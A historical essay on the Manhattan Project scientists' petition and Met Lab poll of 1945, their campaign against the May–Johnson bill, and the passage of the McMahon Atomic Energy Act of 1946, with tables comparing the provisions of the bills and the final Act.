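Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. On 25 July Nichols forwarded it to Groves and recommended sending it on to the president, to help "control the individual activities of the various scientists" and keep them in proper channels. Groves had it for about a week. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe. Harrison put it in the secret file, and Truman never saw it.

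After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude dissension had slowed the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958. The Army's files also contain two undated lists that sort the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but the lists alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

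### The Met Lab poll

While the petition was going round, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels gave a list of numbered options to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some of the people in their groups. Each person wrote down the number of the option nearest his view and put it in an envelope. The vote took place on Thursday 12 July; *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels 1945), as printed, gives the date as "Thursday, July 18", but the 18th was a Wednesday.

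| Option, in shortened form | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46 |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
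| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapons publicly | 16 | 11 |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2 |

Daniels estimated that the 150 voters were about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the group at about 250, which would make the turnout 60 per cent. The section chiefs chose whom to ask, and nobody ran a similar poll at Los Alamos, so the result can't represent the whole project.

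The most popular option, "a military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean bombing an arsenal or a naval base and then pausing, or setting off a harmless explosion for Japanese leaders to see. On the first reading, 61 per cent of voters (options 1 and 2) wanted to attack Japan at once in some form, while on the second, 83 per cent wanted a demonstration first. The first reading fits the wording slightly better, because option 3 uses "experimental" for a display that would hurt nobody. Daniels recorded no explanation of the phrase, and the voters may have understood it differently.

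Later writers could therefore read the figures to suit their own views. The journalist Greg Mitchell writes in *On July 4, 1945* that over 80 per cent favoured "a demonstration shot only". The word "only" is wrong, since people who chose options 2 and 3 accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender. In all, 87 per cent were willing to use the bomb in the end, but few of them supported the existing plan. The Interim Committee had recommended an attack without warning, and only 15 per cent chose full use without giving Japan a second chance to surrender.

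### Why the scientists failed

The scientists acted late, but this explains the failure of Szilard's petition better than that of the Franck Report. Compton delivered the report nine days before the Interim Committee met again. At that meeting the members gave new advice about Stalin and Britain, so they had time to reconsider the attack as well. The petition had almost no chance, because officials completed the order for the strikes on 25 July, six days after Szilard had handed over the signatures and while Truman was in Germany.

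The Army's control over how the scientists' views reached senior officials also mattered. Compton attached his objections to the Franck Report before it reached Stimson's office, and the panel then answered a different question from the one the report raised. Groves and Harrison kept the petition from Truman, to whom it was addressed. This explains why Truman did not hear the scientists, but it doesn't show that he would have agreed with them. Bard, who sat on the committee and could write directly to Stimson's assistant, made a milder request, and it also failed.

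Disagreement among the scientists made them easier to ignore. An official who read the panel's reply would have learned that scientists were split and that the government's four chosen advisers favoured military use. If the panel had backed a demonstration, Stimson would have had to explain why he was overruling it, though he might have done so without much difficulty. In 1947 he wrote that he had reached conclusions similar to the committee's independently. He believed that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his military advisers surrender.

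By June, officials had also been preparing the attack for months. The Army had chosen Tinian as the bombers' base in February. Groves told Stimson in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and by early May officers and scientists were discussing which cities to bomb. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) records that Britain gave its consent on 4 July. The work could continue without a new decision, but a demonstration required somebody senior to stop it and take the blame if the war went on longer.

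These preparations, and the belief among senior officials that the bomb was a legitimate weapon, were probably the main reasons the scientists failed. A better argument or an earlier report would have had to overcome both. A modest request, such as a warning or a longer pause after the first bomb, might still have worked, because it would have required little of the military and Marshall or Stimson might have supported it. The most popular option in the Met Lab poll included a pause of that kind, but the scientists never asked for one separately.

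### Whether Truman had a choice

Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision at all. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real one, by choosing "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare". Bernstein thinks that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris says that Truman decided not to override existing plans.

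Truman said the decision to use the bomb was his, and in a speech he drafted in December 1945 he called it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. According to a note in the Truman Library, he suggested at the meeting of 18 June that Japan should have a chance to surrender after the test. Groves, in an interview from about 1963, said that people wrongly imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered the bombing. Both men had reasons to favour their own accounts, but the surviving documents fit Groves's better on this point.

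Truman had the power to intervene. He supported Stimson in taking Kyoto off the target list, and on 10 August he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. So Norris's description seems the most accurate. Truman could have stopped the attack, but nobody set out the alternatives and asked him to choose between them.

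Truman may not have understood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at military objectives and "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Bernstein and others think that he either misunderstood the weapon or deceived himself. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that he sincerely believed it, perhaps because he had misunderstood the discussion about sparing Kyoto. Wellerstein also thinks it is unclear whether Truman knew that two bombs would fall in quick succession, since the schedule he saw on 24 July listed only one bomb of the tested type for early August.

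If Wellerstein is right, the most useful thing the scientists could have told Truman was that the bomb would destroy a city and the people in it. Szilard wrote in the first version of his petition that the bombs would destroy Japanese cities, but in the version he sent to Washington he wrote only of "attacks on Japan".

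## Stopping the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the project's scientists could discuss atomic policy in public, but for two months most of them kept quiet. In December 1945 Szilard wrote that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, traces the request to Groves and thinks laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. The silence ended when a bill on the domestic control of atomic energy reached Congress on 3 October 1945. Its sponsors were Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado.

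### How the War Department drafted the bill

The bill grew out of a proposal that Bush, Conant and their colleague Irvin Stewart wrote in July 1944. Conant gave it to Stimson that September. It later went to the Interim Committee, which asked George Harrison in June 1945 to prepare legislation. Harrison brought in two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. They modelled the new agency on the Manhattan Project and wanted experts to run it with as little political interference as possible.

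Royall and Marbury's draft put nine commissioners in charge, four of them Army or Navy officers. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. Four advisory boards of technically qualified people would cover military uses, industry, research and medicine. An administrator and a deputy would run the agency day to day.

Bush and Conant were among the draft's first critics. At the Interim Committee's meeting of 19 July, three days after the Trinity test, both wanted an all-civilian commission. Royall answered that military questions dominated the field and Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought a military advisory board would protect the services' interests well enough, provided the president could hand the whole field to the military in war or a threatened emergency. Groves suggested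 that some commissioners should have military experience without representing the Army or Navy.

Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping powers over research. The members agreed that the bill should require the commission to set a quantitative limit below which university laboratories could work freely. Karl Compton suggested basing the limit on the energy an experiment released. Bush thought the censorship provisions too broad and wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. He also asked for a statement that the commission would normally rely on universities for basic research, without which the bill would conflict with his own plan for a national research foundation.

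Groves instead asked that the administrator work under general rules and not need the commission's approval for individual decisions. This would have left a part-time commission with little say in daily business.

Several of the complaints that scientists made in October had already come up in July, at a meeting that scientists in the laboratories knew nothing about. Bush and Conant got part of what they wanted, because the bill sent to Congress reserved no seats for military officers. After Hiroshima the drafters could consult more widely, and in August Truman had the bill circulated to the agencies it affected. Only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

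Truman sent Congress a message on the day May and Johnson introduced the bill. He told reporters he wanted a commission to control atomic energy so that it would not become a monopoly (Truman Library, *President's News Conference*). The message called for security regulations with suitable penalties (Truman Library, 1945). Truman admitted his measures "may seem drastic and far reaching", but said the forces involved were too dangerous for ordinary rules.

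### What the bill provided

The nine commissioners would work part-time. The Interim Committee had decided in July to pay them by the day, because it thought salaried posts would attract political pressure. It planned to pay the only two senior full-time officials, the administrator and the deputy, about $15,000 and $12,000 a year. Either could be a serving military officer. The bill's emphasis on the administrator's duty to keep the deputy fully informed made some readers suspect that the Army expected to fill one post and the Navy the other.

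The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. According to Drueding, he could remove them at any time for causes in the "national interest". He could have interpreted that phrase broadly, but he would still have had less control over the commissioners than over a department head, whom he could dismiss without giving a reason.

The commission would take custody of ores, plants, stocks, technical information, contracts and patents. It would have full power over research that involved fission or transmutation on any scale. Physicists had been transmuting elements, or changing one into another, in university laboratories for years, so the power reached well beyond bomb work. The commission was supposed to encourage research in universities and hospitals, but Drueding's summary of the bill mentions no quantitative limit like the one Conant had asked for.

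The commission could also keep any information secret at its source, and it would write the security rules itself, so a physicist could not have learned from the bill which conversations might send him to prison. Garisto gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while Gosling gives ten years and $100,000. Drueding agrees with Gosling on the penalty for breaking the rules, and gives a maximum of thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger the country. The larger fines are more likely to be right, since Drueding took her figures from Alice Kimball Smith's detailed history of the movement.

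In Drueding's view, the scientists were even more alarmed by what the bill left out. It made no allowance for a future agreement on international control, and it dealt almost entirely with military uses. Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the machinery of control while some people thought its purpose was to build power plants and others thought it was to bomb Russia first.

### Two days of hearings

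May had the bill sent to his own committee, which heard witnesses on 9 October, six days after he introduced it. Four members of the wartime leadership testified: Groves, Bush, Conant and Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war. Nobody from the laboratories spoke before May closed the hearings.

Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the same time, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group formed at the Met Lab after the war, met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos who had worked with Fermi since the Columbia experiments of 1939, reported that people at Los Alamos expected an Army man as administrator, a Navy man as his deputy, and commissioners too busy with their main jobs to supervise either.

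Over the next few days the scientists protested against both the bill and the short hearing. In a headline, the *Chicago Sun* accused the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress. By Monday 15 October several scientists were working from an informal headquarters in the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they asked the public to support their demand for longer hearings. May's committee gave way and heard witnesses for a second day on 18 October.

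Szilard and Anderson spoke against the bill. Arthur Compton criticised its security provisions and regretted that it contained so little about the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer supported it, but wanted it amended so that the new commission would not hold up scientific work. He argued that Congress should act soon so that physicists could return to their research, and that a domestic law would give international negotiations something to build on. His reasons were sensible, since the laboratories had no settled future and every month without a law made planning harder.

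Other scientists attacked the bill outside May's hearings. A *New York Times* report of 19 October, which New Zealand's Evening Star carried as *Atomic Energy* (1945), quoted Harold Urey's warning that the bill would create "a potential dictator of science" and signal to the world that the United States was starting an arms race. Howard Curtis, a physicist from Oak Ridge, said that a foreign scientist reading it would assume the Americans were preparing to bomb his country. Ten days after the first hearing, the correspondent judged that the bill's chances of passing in its existing form had fallen substantially.

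Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that a few scientists had talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. There is no sign that anyone did, and legal methods were already working. The same article said protests had flooded May's committee, which had begun to overhaul the bill. The committee approved an amended version in early November, but the House never voted on it.

### The split among the scientists

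The Scientific Panel had asked colleagues to trust its four members and not try to influence the legislation. Anderson now wrote to William Higinbotham, who chaired the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, that his confidence in all four was shaken. He believed that "these worthy men were duped" and had never had a chance to see the bill.

On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release. They said the country needed domestic legislation quickly and that well-informed people had prepared this bill. They hoped to calm the argument until the panel could meet the following week, but many scientists took the telegram as an insult. A rumour spread that Groves had described the bill to the panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Drueding finds no proof of this, but thinks it fits how the panelists behaved later.

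Oppenheimer's support was qualified. He told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything" under it. He said a wise commission would have almost complete freedom, but he did not know whether the commission would be wise. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* called his support half-hearted and reported him as saying that total control should not be the "pattern for the future". He also told Congress that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics".

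Oppenheimer accepted a bad bill because he expected good people to administer it. He had worked with Groves for two and a half years and had won Los Alamos a partial exemption from compartmentalization. The scientists in Chicago had no comparable reason for confidence, because they had sent reports and a petition up the chain of command and received no answer.

Compton had not signed the telegram and publicly objected to the bill, but he disliked the younger scientists' methods. He advised those who commented on politics to say that they spoke as citizens, not as scientists. He complained privately to his brother that some of "our scientific boys" had helped to "muddy the waters" by taking their views to congressmen. Drueding points out that neither Compton nor Oppenheimer seemed to see any contradiction with the political advice they themselves gave by invitation. Compton's distinction was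 also hard to apply, because whether secrecy would slow a rival was partly a question about physics, which a senator would naturally ask a physicist.

Los Alamos was slower than the other sites to oppose the bill. Oppenheimer telephoned and telegraphed his former staff to say that he was working to improve it and that their public opposition would do harm. On 16 October Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group that Los Alamos was discussing the bill "for all we are worth" but had not reached agreement. Drueding argues that the sites differed because scientists who had worked under strict compartmentalization during the war were the most opposed to continuing it. That is likely, but loyalty to Oppenheimer could also have caused the hesitation, and three laboratories are too few to separate the two causes.

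### The associations and their Washington office

The scientists could react within days because they had formed groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos soon after the bombings, and these groups kept in touch by telegram and telephone. Nobody has reliable membership figures, but one petition from the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge reportedly carried more than a hundred signatures.

Some scientists had been politically active before the war. The American Association of Scientific Workers started in Boston in 1938 and resembled a trade union. Oppenheimer was an early member. The association split after the Soviet Union signed its 1939 pact with Germany. The Army then built a few large laboratories, which brought together far more scientists than any association had.

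By 31 October people from every major project site had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The groups agreed to send representatives and to meet senators three times a week. Volunteers from the laboratories came and went, and did some of their lobbying over meals. They taught basic nuclear physics along with their politics, because few members of Congress knew anything about the subject and there was no existing policy to follow.

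Most of the volunteers were young. Of 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. They had the support of two well-known scientists, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon. Condon had been Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos for a few weeks in 1943 and left largely because he objected to Groves's security rules.

Lawyers and officials supplied skills that the physicists lacked. Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, helped the Met Lab group analyse the bill. In Washington the scientists' most useful contacts were James Newman and Byron Miller, lawyers in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which coordinated the government's return to peacetime work. They could explain to the scientists how Congress worked and argue against the War Department inside the executive branch. Miller later published a history of the legislation,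 *A Law Is Passed* (Miller 1948).

The movement raised money through repeated appeals by letter and telegram, and had no dedicated fundraising body until 1946, when Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. The autumn campaign therefore depended mainly on volunteers and on laboratories willing to spare them.

The scientists' public message was "No secret; no defense; world control". The first two parts echoed the Franck Report's case that the country could not protect itself alone, and both supported the third, their main aim. In October, however, their immediate task was to stop the May–Johnson bill, and people with no opinion on world control could help. According to the National WWII Museum, the public generally supported the scientists, as did large organisations such as the Farm Bureau.

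The historian Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, called the episode "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". The scientists were new to politics, which helped them because reporters were curious about people who had secretly built the bomb and were now disagreeing in public with the general who had run the project.

### The Senate and the president

Some senators had taken up atomic energy before the War Department's bill appeared. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a dispatch dated 7 September, reported two proposals. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, wanted a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the control of the atomic bomb. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first year in the Senate, introduced a bill for federal control and a ban on private exploitation.

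When Johnson tried to send the new bill to the Senate Military Affairs Committee, Vandenberg blocked him. Vandenberg still wanted his joint committee, which the House had not approved, to handle the bill. He could object on those grounds without having to judge the bill's contents. The Senate bill still had no committee while the House committee was holding its first hearing.

McMahon proposed resolving the impasse with a special committee of the Senate alone. The Senate agreed in late October, and McMahon became chairman despite his lack of seniority because he had proposed the committee. Johnson also got a seat, and the other members included several conservatives who thought well of the Army, so the committee was far from certain to reject the War Department's approach. But its creation ended the Military Affairs Committee's claim to the subject and gave McMahon control of the staff and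 the hearings.

He chose people who disliked the bill. Newman became the committee's counsel, and Condon, who had just taken over the National Bureau of Standards from Lyman Briggs, became its scientific adviser. Condon and other scientists taught the senators nuclear physics before the public hearings opened in late November. For the first time since 1940, critics of the Army's management held official positions close to the people deciding about atomic energy.

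Newman was also lobbying the White House. He objected that a part-time commission whose members the president could not freely remove would have enormous powers and answer to nobody in particular. This argument differed from the scientists' and appealed to officials who wanted Truman to control his own administration, whatever they thought about free research.

Garisto writes that Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Truman made his new position public in February 1946, in a letter to McMahon saying that a commission should consist "exclusively of civilians". He attributed the change to further study, new technical information and the public opinion expressed at the hearings (Truman Library, 1946). A president would naturally give a committee chairman such reasons for changing his mind, so the letter does not settle whether Newman's argument or the public protest mattered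 more.

### Whether the bill meant military control

Opponents told the public that the bill would put atomic energy under military control. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes Congress, and eventually Truman, as rejecting it for that reason. The Army's official history holds that the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, and that McMahon presented the choice as sharper than it was. The bill's provisions can support either reading.

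| Provision | Evidence of civilian control | Evidence of military control |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no seat is reserved for an officer | Officers are eligible, and part-time members may leave decisions to the administrator |
| Administrator and deputy | Both work under a commission and may be civilians | Both may be serving officers |
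| Removal | The president can remove commissioners in the national interest | The president has limited means of correcting a commission that defers to the Army |
| Research | The commission must encourage work in universities and hospitals | The commission has full power over research on fission, which the bill treats mainly as a military subject |

The bill permitted military control without requiring it. Drueding, who sympathises with the scientists, agrees that it was not an open grab for power by the Army. Taken literally, the bill would even have reduced the Army's power, because Groves, who already ran every plant and laboratory, would have had to hand them to a commission.

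The scientists were nevertheless right to look past the formal arrangement. Nine part-time commissioners would have taken over a huge organisation that few outsiders understood, and would have depended on whoever was already running it. Groves had asked in July for an administrator who could act without the commissioners' approval. The Army could have kept most of its influence if Truman had appointed friends of its officers, or simply busy men, but with active commissioners and a civilian administrator, the same law could have worked much as the scientists wanted. Oppenheimer had made this point, but he was more willing to take the risk.

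The slogan "military control" was less accurate about secrecy. Civilian commissioners could have used the bill's powers over research and publication as severely as generals, so barring officers would not have met the scientists' complaint about free exchange. But "military control" was easier to explain, and Americans had long distrusted standing armies. Time connected the two issues when it reported that, to the scientists, the bill's emphasis on secrecy seemed to reflect an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon.

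### What defeated the bill

The two main histories of the fight have opposite weaknesses. Alice Kimball Smith drew on the movement's letters and papers, and Drueding complains that she is too uncritical of the people in it. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson wrote the official account for the Atomic Energy Commission. Hewlett could use classified files, but The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* notes that, by Hewlett's own account, officials could change his text. The order of events is a better guide to who caused what than the sympathies in either book.

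The scientists did not cause the first delay in the Senate. Vandenberg had asked for a joint committee a month before the bill became public, and he held the bill up before the Chicago group had read it. McMahon had introduced his own bill in September and had good political reasons to want a new committee. Both men saw without the scientists' help that atomic energy was an important subject on which a senator could make his name.

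The scientists had a much clearer effect in the House. May reopened his hearings only after the protests, and his committee then revised the bill. No other organised group was objecting on that scale in mid-October. Without the scientists, the House would probably have passed the bill that month, and the Senate would have come under pressure to follow.

The scientists also gave McMahon a reason to write a different bill. If the only dispute had been about jurisdiction, the new Senate committee could have approved the War Department's bill with small amendments. The scientists supplied expert witnesses and showed that the government's scientific advisers did not speak for the laboratories. Compton's testimony was especially useful on this point because he was one of those advisers.

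Newman and his colleagues probably influenced Truman most, since they had access to the White House and the scientists largely did not. But Truman took several weeks to act on their complaint about presidential authority, and by then newspaper coverage had made the bill an embarrassment, so he lost little by dropping it. The public protest and the private advice reinforced each other.

The scientists' position had improved greatly since the summer, when the bombing could go ahead without a new decision. In October the War Department needed Congress to act, so a delay in either chamber helped the bill's opponents. Instead of having to persuade one small committee to reverse its advice, the scientists could go straight to legislators and reporters, and they found officials and senators who wanted the same result for different reasons. Scientists were still divided, however, and three of the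 four best-placed physicists opposed the campaign.

After the defeat, the country still had no atomic energy law and the Army still ran the plants. On 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill, which Newman and Miller had helped to write.

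## Passing the McMahon Act

On 20 December 1945 Senator McMahon ended a run of daily hearings and introduced S. 1717, his substitute for the May–Johnson bill. The scientists had spent the autumn attacking May–Johnson. Over the next seven months they had to defend McMahon's bill and decide how much of it they could give up.

### Who drafted the bill

James Newman and Byron Miller, the government lawyers who had opposed the War Department's bill inside the executive branch, drafted much of the McMahon bill. Edward Levi, who had analysed the War Department's bill for the Chicago scientists, also helped. Miller's papers include drafts of the legislation, according to the American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*. A pro-nuclear Atomic Insights blog post, *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, calls Miller one of the people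 most responsible for writing the law.

Some accounts credit the Senate Military Affairs Committee instead. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Vandenberg had kept that committee from taking up the subject, and Edwin Johnson, one of its senior members, sponsored the rival bill. The Senate had assigned atomic energy to McMahon's Special Committee on 22 October. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, calls McMahon the principal author. He sponsored and managed the bill, but he had known little about atomic energy when he became chairman and relied heavily on his staff.

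The drafters had therefore spent two months listening to the scientists' complaints. They also wanted the president to be able to control the commission.

### What the bill proposed

The McMahon bill put atomic energy under five full-time commissioners, where the May–Johnson bill had nine part-time ones. The scientists' main worry about the earlier arrangement had been that an administrator could ignore part-time commissioners, and full-time ones would be harder to ignore. The president would appoint the commissioners and could dismiss them at any time. Serving military officers could not be commissioners, because existing law barred them from civilian posts and the bill made no exception.

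The commission would own all fissionable material, such as uranium-235 and plutonium, and the plants that produced it in quantity. One reason for such broad ownership was that a pile running on natural uranium makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants a bomb. A government that let companies own piles and their products would have had to monitor them all.

The bill appealed to most physicists because of its section on information. Y-12 quotes the bill's stated purpose of providing for "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" with related technical information. Section 9 permitted basic scientific information to be freely disseminated.

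This depended on telling basic science from technology, which was harder than the bill suggested. Fermi's graphite measurement, which Szilard had fought to keep secret in 1940, was basic physics by any ordinary definition, but it was also useful to anyone building a reactor. The drafters could reply that a few awkward cases didn't justify controlling all of nuclear physics, and that foreign scientists would repeat such measurements within a few years. But an opponent could easily find examples of useful information that the bill would give away.

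Truman supported most of this. In a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, published by the Truman Library, he called for an all-civilian commission, government ownership of fissionable material, and compulsory licensing of private patents. From then on, the War Department was arguing against the president's stated policy.

### The hearings and Groves's objections

The committee opened hearings on the new bill on 22 January. The published record, the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy's *Atomic energy act of 1946, hearings* (1946), covers sessions through 27 February and two more days in April. AIP's list of the committee's eleven senators includes Johnson, southern Democrats such as Harry Byrd and Richard Russell, and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral and Connecticut's other senator alongside McMahon.

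*The McMahon Bill*, a page adapted from the Energy Department's history, summarises Groves's reasons for opposing the bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small. He objected to full-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would serve part-time. He also wanted the armed forces, not the commission, to have custody of finished weapons.

He had a reasonable point about recruitment. The best-known scientists and industrialists had other jobs, and Bush and Conant had run much of the war's research while still heading their own institutions. But a part-time board would also have suited him because it would have left more to the administrator. The government could instead get eminent people by putting them on an advisory committee, and the final Act created one.

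Custody was a more difficult question. A wartime commander would want his weapons at hand, and transferring them between agencies might cause delay in an emergency. Supporters of the bill saw that delay as a protection, because nobody in the military could then use an atomic bomb on his own initiative. Congress eventually passed a clause that left the matter to the president. As The President and the Bomb explains, he could direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces or authorise the forces to make their own. The Act did not specify who could order the use of these weapons.

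### The Canadian spy case

On 16 February, while the hearings continued, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about it. The authorities arrested 22 people. Members of Congress feared that Soviet agents were systematically stealing atomic secrets.

McMahon called a closed session of his committee and heard Groves, Secretary of State Byrnes, and FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover. Groves revealed that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. May had worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal and had visited the Met Lab during the war. Scientists outside the room could not discuss this evidence or explain how much the leaked information mattered.

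The case had less bearing on the bill than its effect on Congress suggests. May had spied during the war, under the secrecy rules that Groves wanted to keep, and had broken an undertaking that already carried criminal penalties. Allowing or forbidding American physicists to publish basic science would have made no difference to him. If anything, the case supported the scientists' view that other countries would soon have the information anyway.

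But it did damage the assumption behind the December bill, that scientists could be trusted to judge for themselves what was safe to share. May had the right credentials, and he had decided on his own authority that the Soviet Union ought to know. Drueding writes that ordinary communication between colleagues began to look like a security risk, and that opponents portrayed scientists who disagreed with tightening the bill as potential spies. Defending free exchange in public had become risky for physicists and, to some extent, for senators who defended it on their behalf.

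The case probably sped up a change that was already coming. Relations with the Soviet Union were worsening that winter, and several committee members had never liked the information section. Y-12 attributes the increasingly conservative position on control to growing suspicion of Soviet intentions and does not mention the arrests. Still, the timing was unlucky for the scientists, because the committee was about to go through the bill line by line.

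### Vandenberg's amendment

The December bill gave the Army and Navy no formal way to influence the commission. In March Vandenberg proposed a military board to fill this gap, and the committee adopted the idea over McMahon's opposition. The board could advise the commission on any matter it considered relevant to the common defence and security. If it disagreed with the commission, it could appeal to the president.

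Vandenberg could say that this left civilians in charge, because the board would have no vote or veto and a civilian president would settle any dispute. It was also hard to deny that people who might have to use atomic weapons, or defend the country against them, had a right to know what the commission was doing.

Critics objected to the board's reach. Almost everything in atomic energy bears on security, including the training of physicists and the sale of isotopes to hospitals. Since the board would decide what was relevant, it could have inspected all the commission's work and contested any part of it. Five new commissioners might well have avoided decisions they expected the board to appeal.

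The scientists and their allies asked the public to write to the committee. They had been in contact with large membership organisations since the autumn, and the National WWII Museum lists the General Federation of Women's Clubs among the groups that backed them. The committee received tens of thousands of letters and telegrams, nearly all against the amendment. McMahon could now tell his colleagues that the public supported him, which he could not have shown with testimony from a few physicists.

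In early April Vandenberg accepted a narrower version, and the board became the Military Liaison Committee. Most importantly, its remit shrank from everything to do with defence and security to the military applications of atomic energy. Under the Act as passed, the Secretaries of War and the Navy chose the committee's members. If the committee objected to something the commission did, it had to persuade one of those secretaries, who could then take the dispute to the president.

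Some of the original problem remained. The Liaison Committee still judged for itself which matters related to military applications, and the Act named the control of information about weapons as one of them. The commission also had to keep the committee fully informed. But the new wording helped, because an officer who wanted to interfere with medical research would have had to explain how that research related to weapons.

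Vandenberg was a senior Republican whose support McMahon needed, and he had earlier helped the scientists by holding up the May–Johnson bill. He did not want to be remembered for giving the Army control of atomic energy. The letters gave him a reason to compromise, and McMahon had one too because he was having trouble getting a majority. The public campaign probably got the amendment narrowed, but it could not remove the military's say, which nearly all the committee's members wanted.

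### From the committee to the president

McMahon submitted the committee's report on the bill to the Senate on 19 April, with an explanation of its provisions (McMahon, 1946, *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717*). The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, with no recorded opposition. It passed so easily because the hard bargaining had taken place in committee, and conservatives such as Johnson could now accept the result.

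The bill had a harder time in the House, where it went to May's Military Affairs Committee, which had approved the War Department's bill the previous November. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, defended what was left of its provisions for sharing information. She answered the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb by arguing that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could prolong the country's lead in research. She was making the Franck committee's argument about secrecy in a form more attractive to Congress.

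Opponents proposed amendments that would have put military officers on the commission and tightened security further. On 20 July the House passed an amended bill by 265 votes to 79. The margin is a poor measure of House support for civilian control, since a member could have voted for the bill because he liked the amendments.

A conference of senators and representatives reconciled the two versions. *The McMahon Bill* reports that the conference removed most of the House's substantive changes. The commissioners remained civilians, but a military officer would direct the commission's Division of Military Application, which would oversee work on weapons.

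The House also objected to the Senate's sharp limits on private patents. Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended the limits to the conference for ninety minutes. Atomic Insights suggests that he may have been protecting his oil shale interests from a future competitor. The blog also quotes Miller, who wrote that Millikin had studied the objections carefully and concluded that only the Senate's section would preserve secrecy and serve the public, whose taxes had paid for the entire field. Miller had helped write the law he was defending, but his explanation is enough without the oil shale, since a patent normally has to disclose how an invention works, which would have undermined the rest of the Act.

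Both houses accepted the conference version on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### The three texts

The table shows how the two bills and the final Act dealt with the main questions. The last column is based on the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946).

| Subject | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time; the president can remove them in the "national interest" | Five, full-time; the president can remove them at will | Five, full-time, with no other employment; staggered five-year terms after an initial two years; removal for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance |
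| Military role | Officers may serve as commissioners, administrator or deputy | No exemption to let serving officers join the commission, and no liaison body | Military Liaison Committee with a right of appeal through the service secretaries; an officer directs the Division of Military Application |
| Research | Commission has full power over work on fission and transmutation | Commission supports independent research | Commission supports private research but controls the supply of fissionable material |
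| Secrecy | Commission writes the rules and can keep any information secret | Basic science is free; technical information is released liberally | Restricted data is secret until the commission releases it |
| Penalties for disclosure | Up to 10 years in prison, or 30 with intent to endanger the country | Mainly those of the existing Espionage Act | Up to 10 years with reason to believe disclosure will cause harm; up to 20 with intent to help a foreign country; death or life with intent to injure the United States |
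| Patents | Commission takes custody of patents along with plants and materials | Limits on private patents, with compulsory licensing | No patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material; compulsory licensing of others that affect the public interest |
| Congressional oversight | Senate confirms commissioners; no special committee | Senate confirms commissioners; no special committee | Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission must keep informed |

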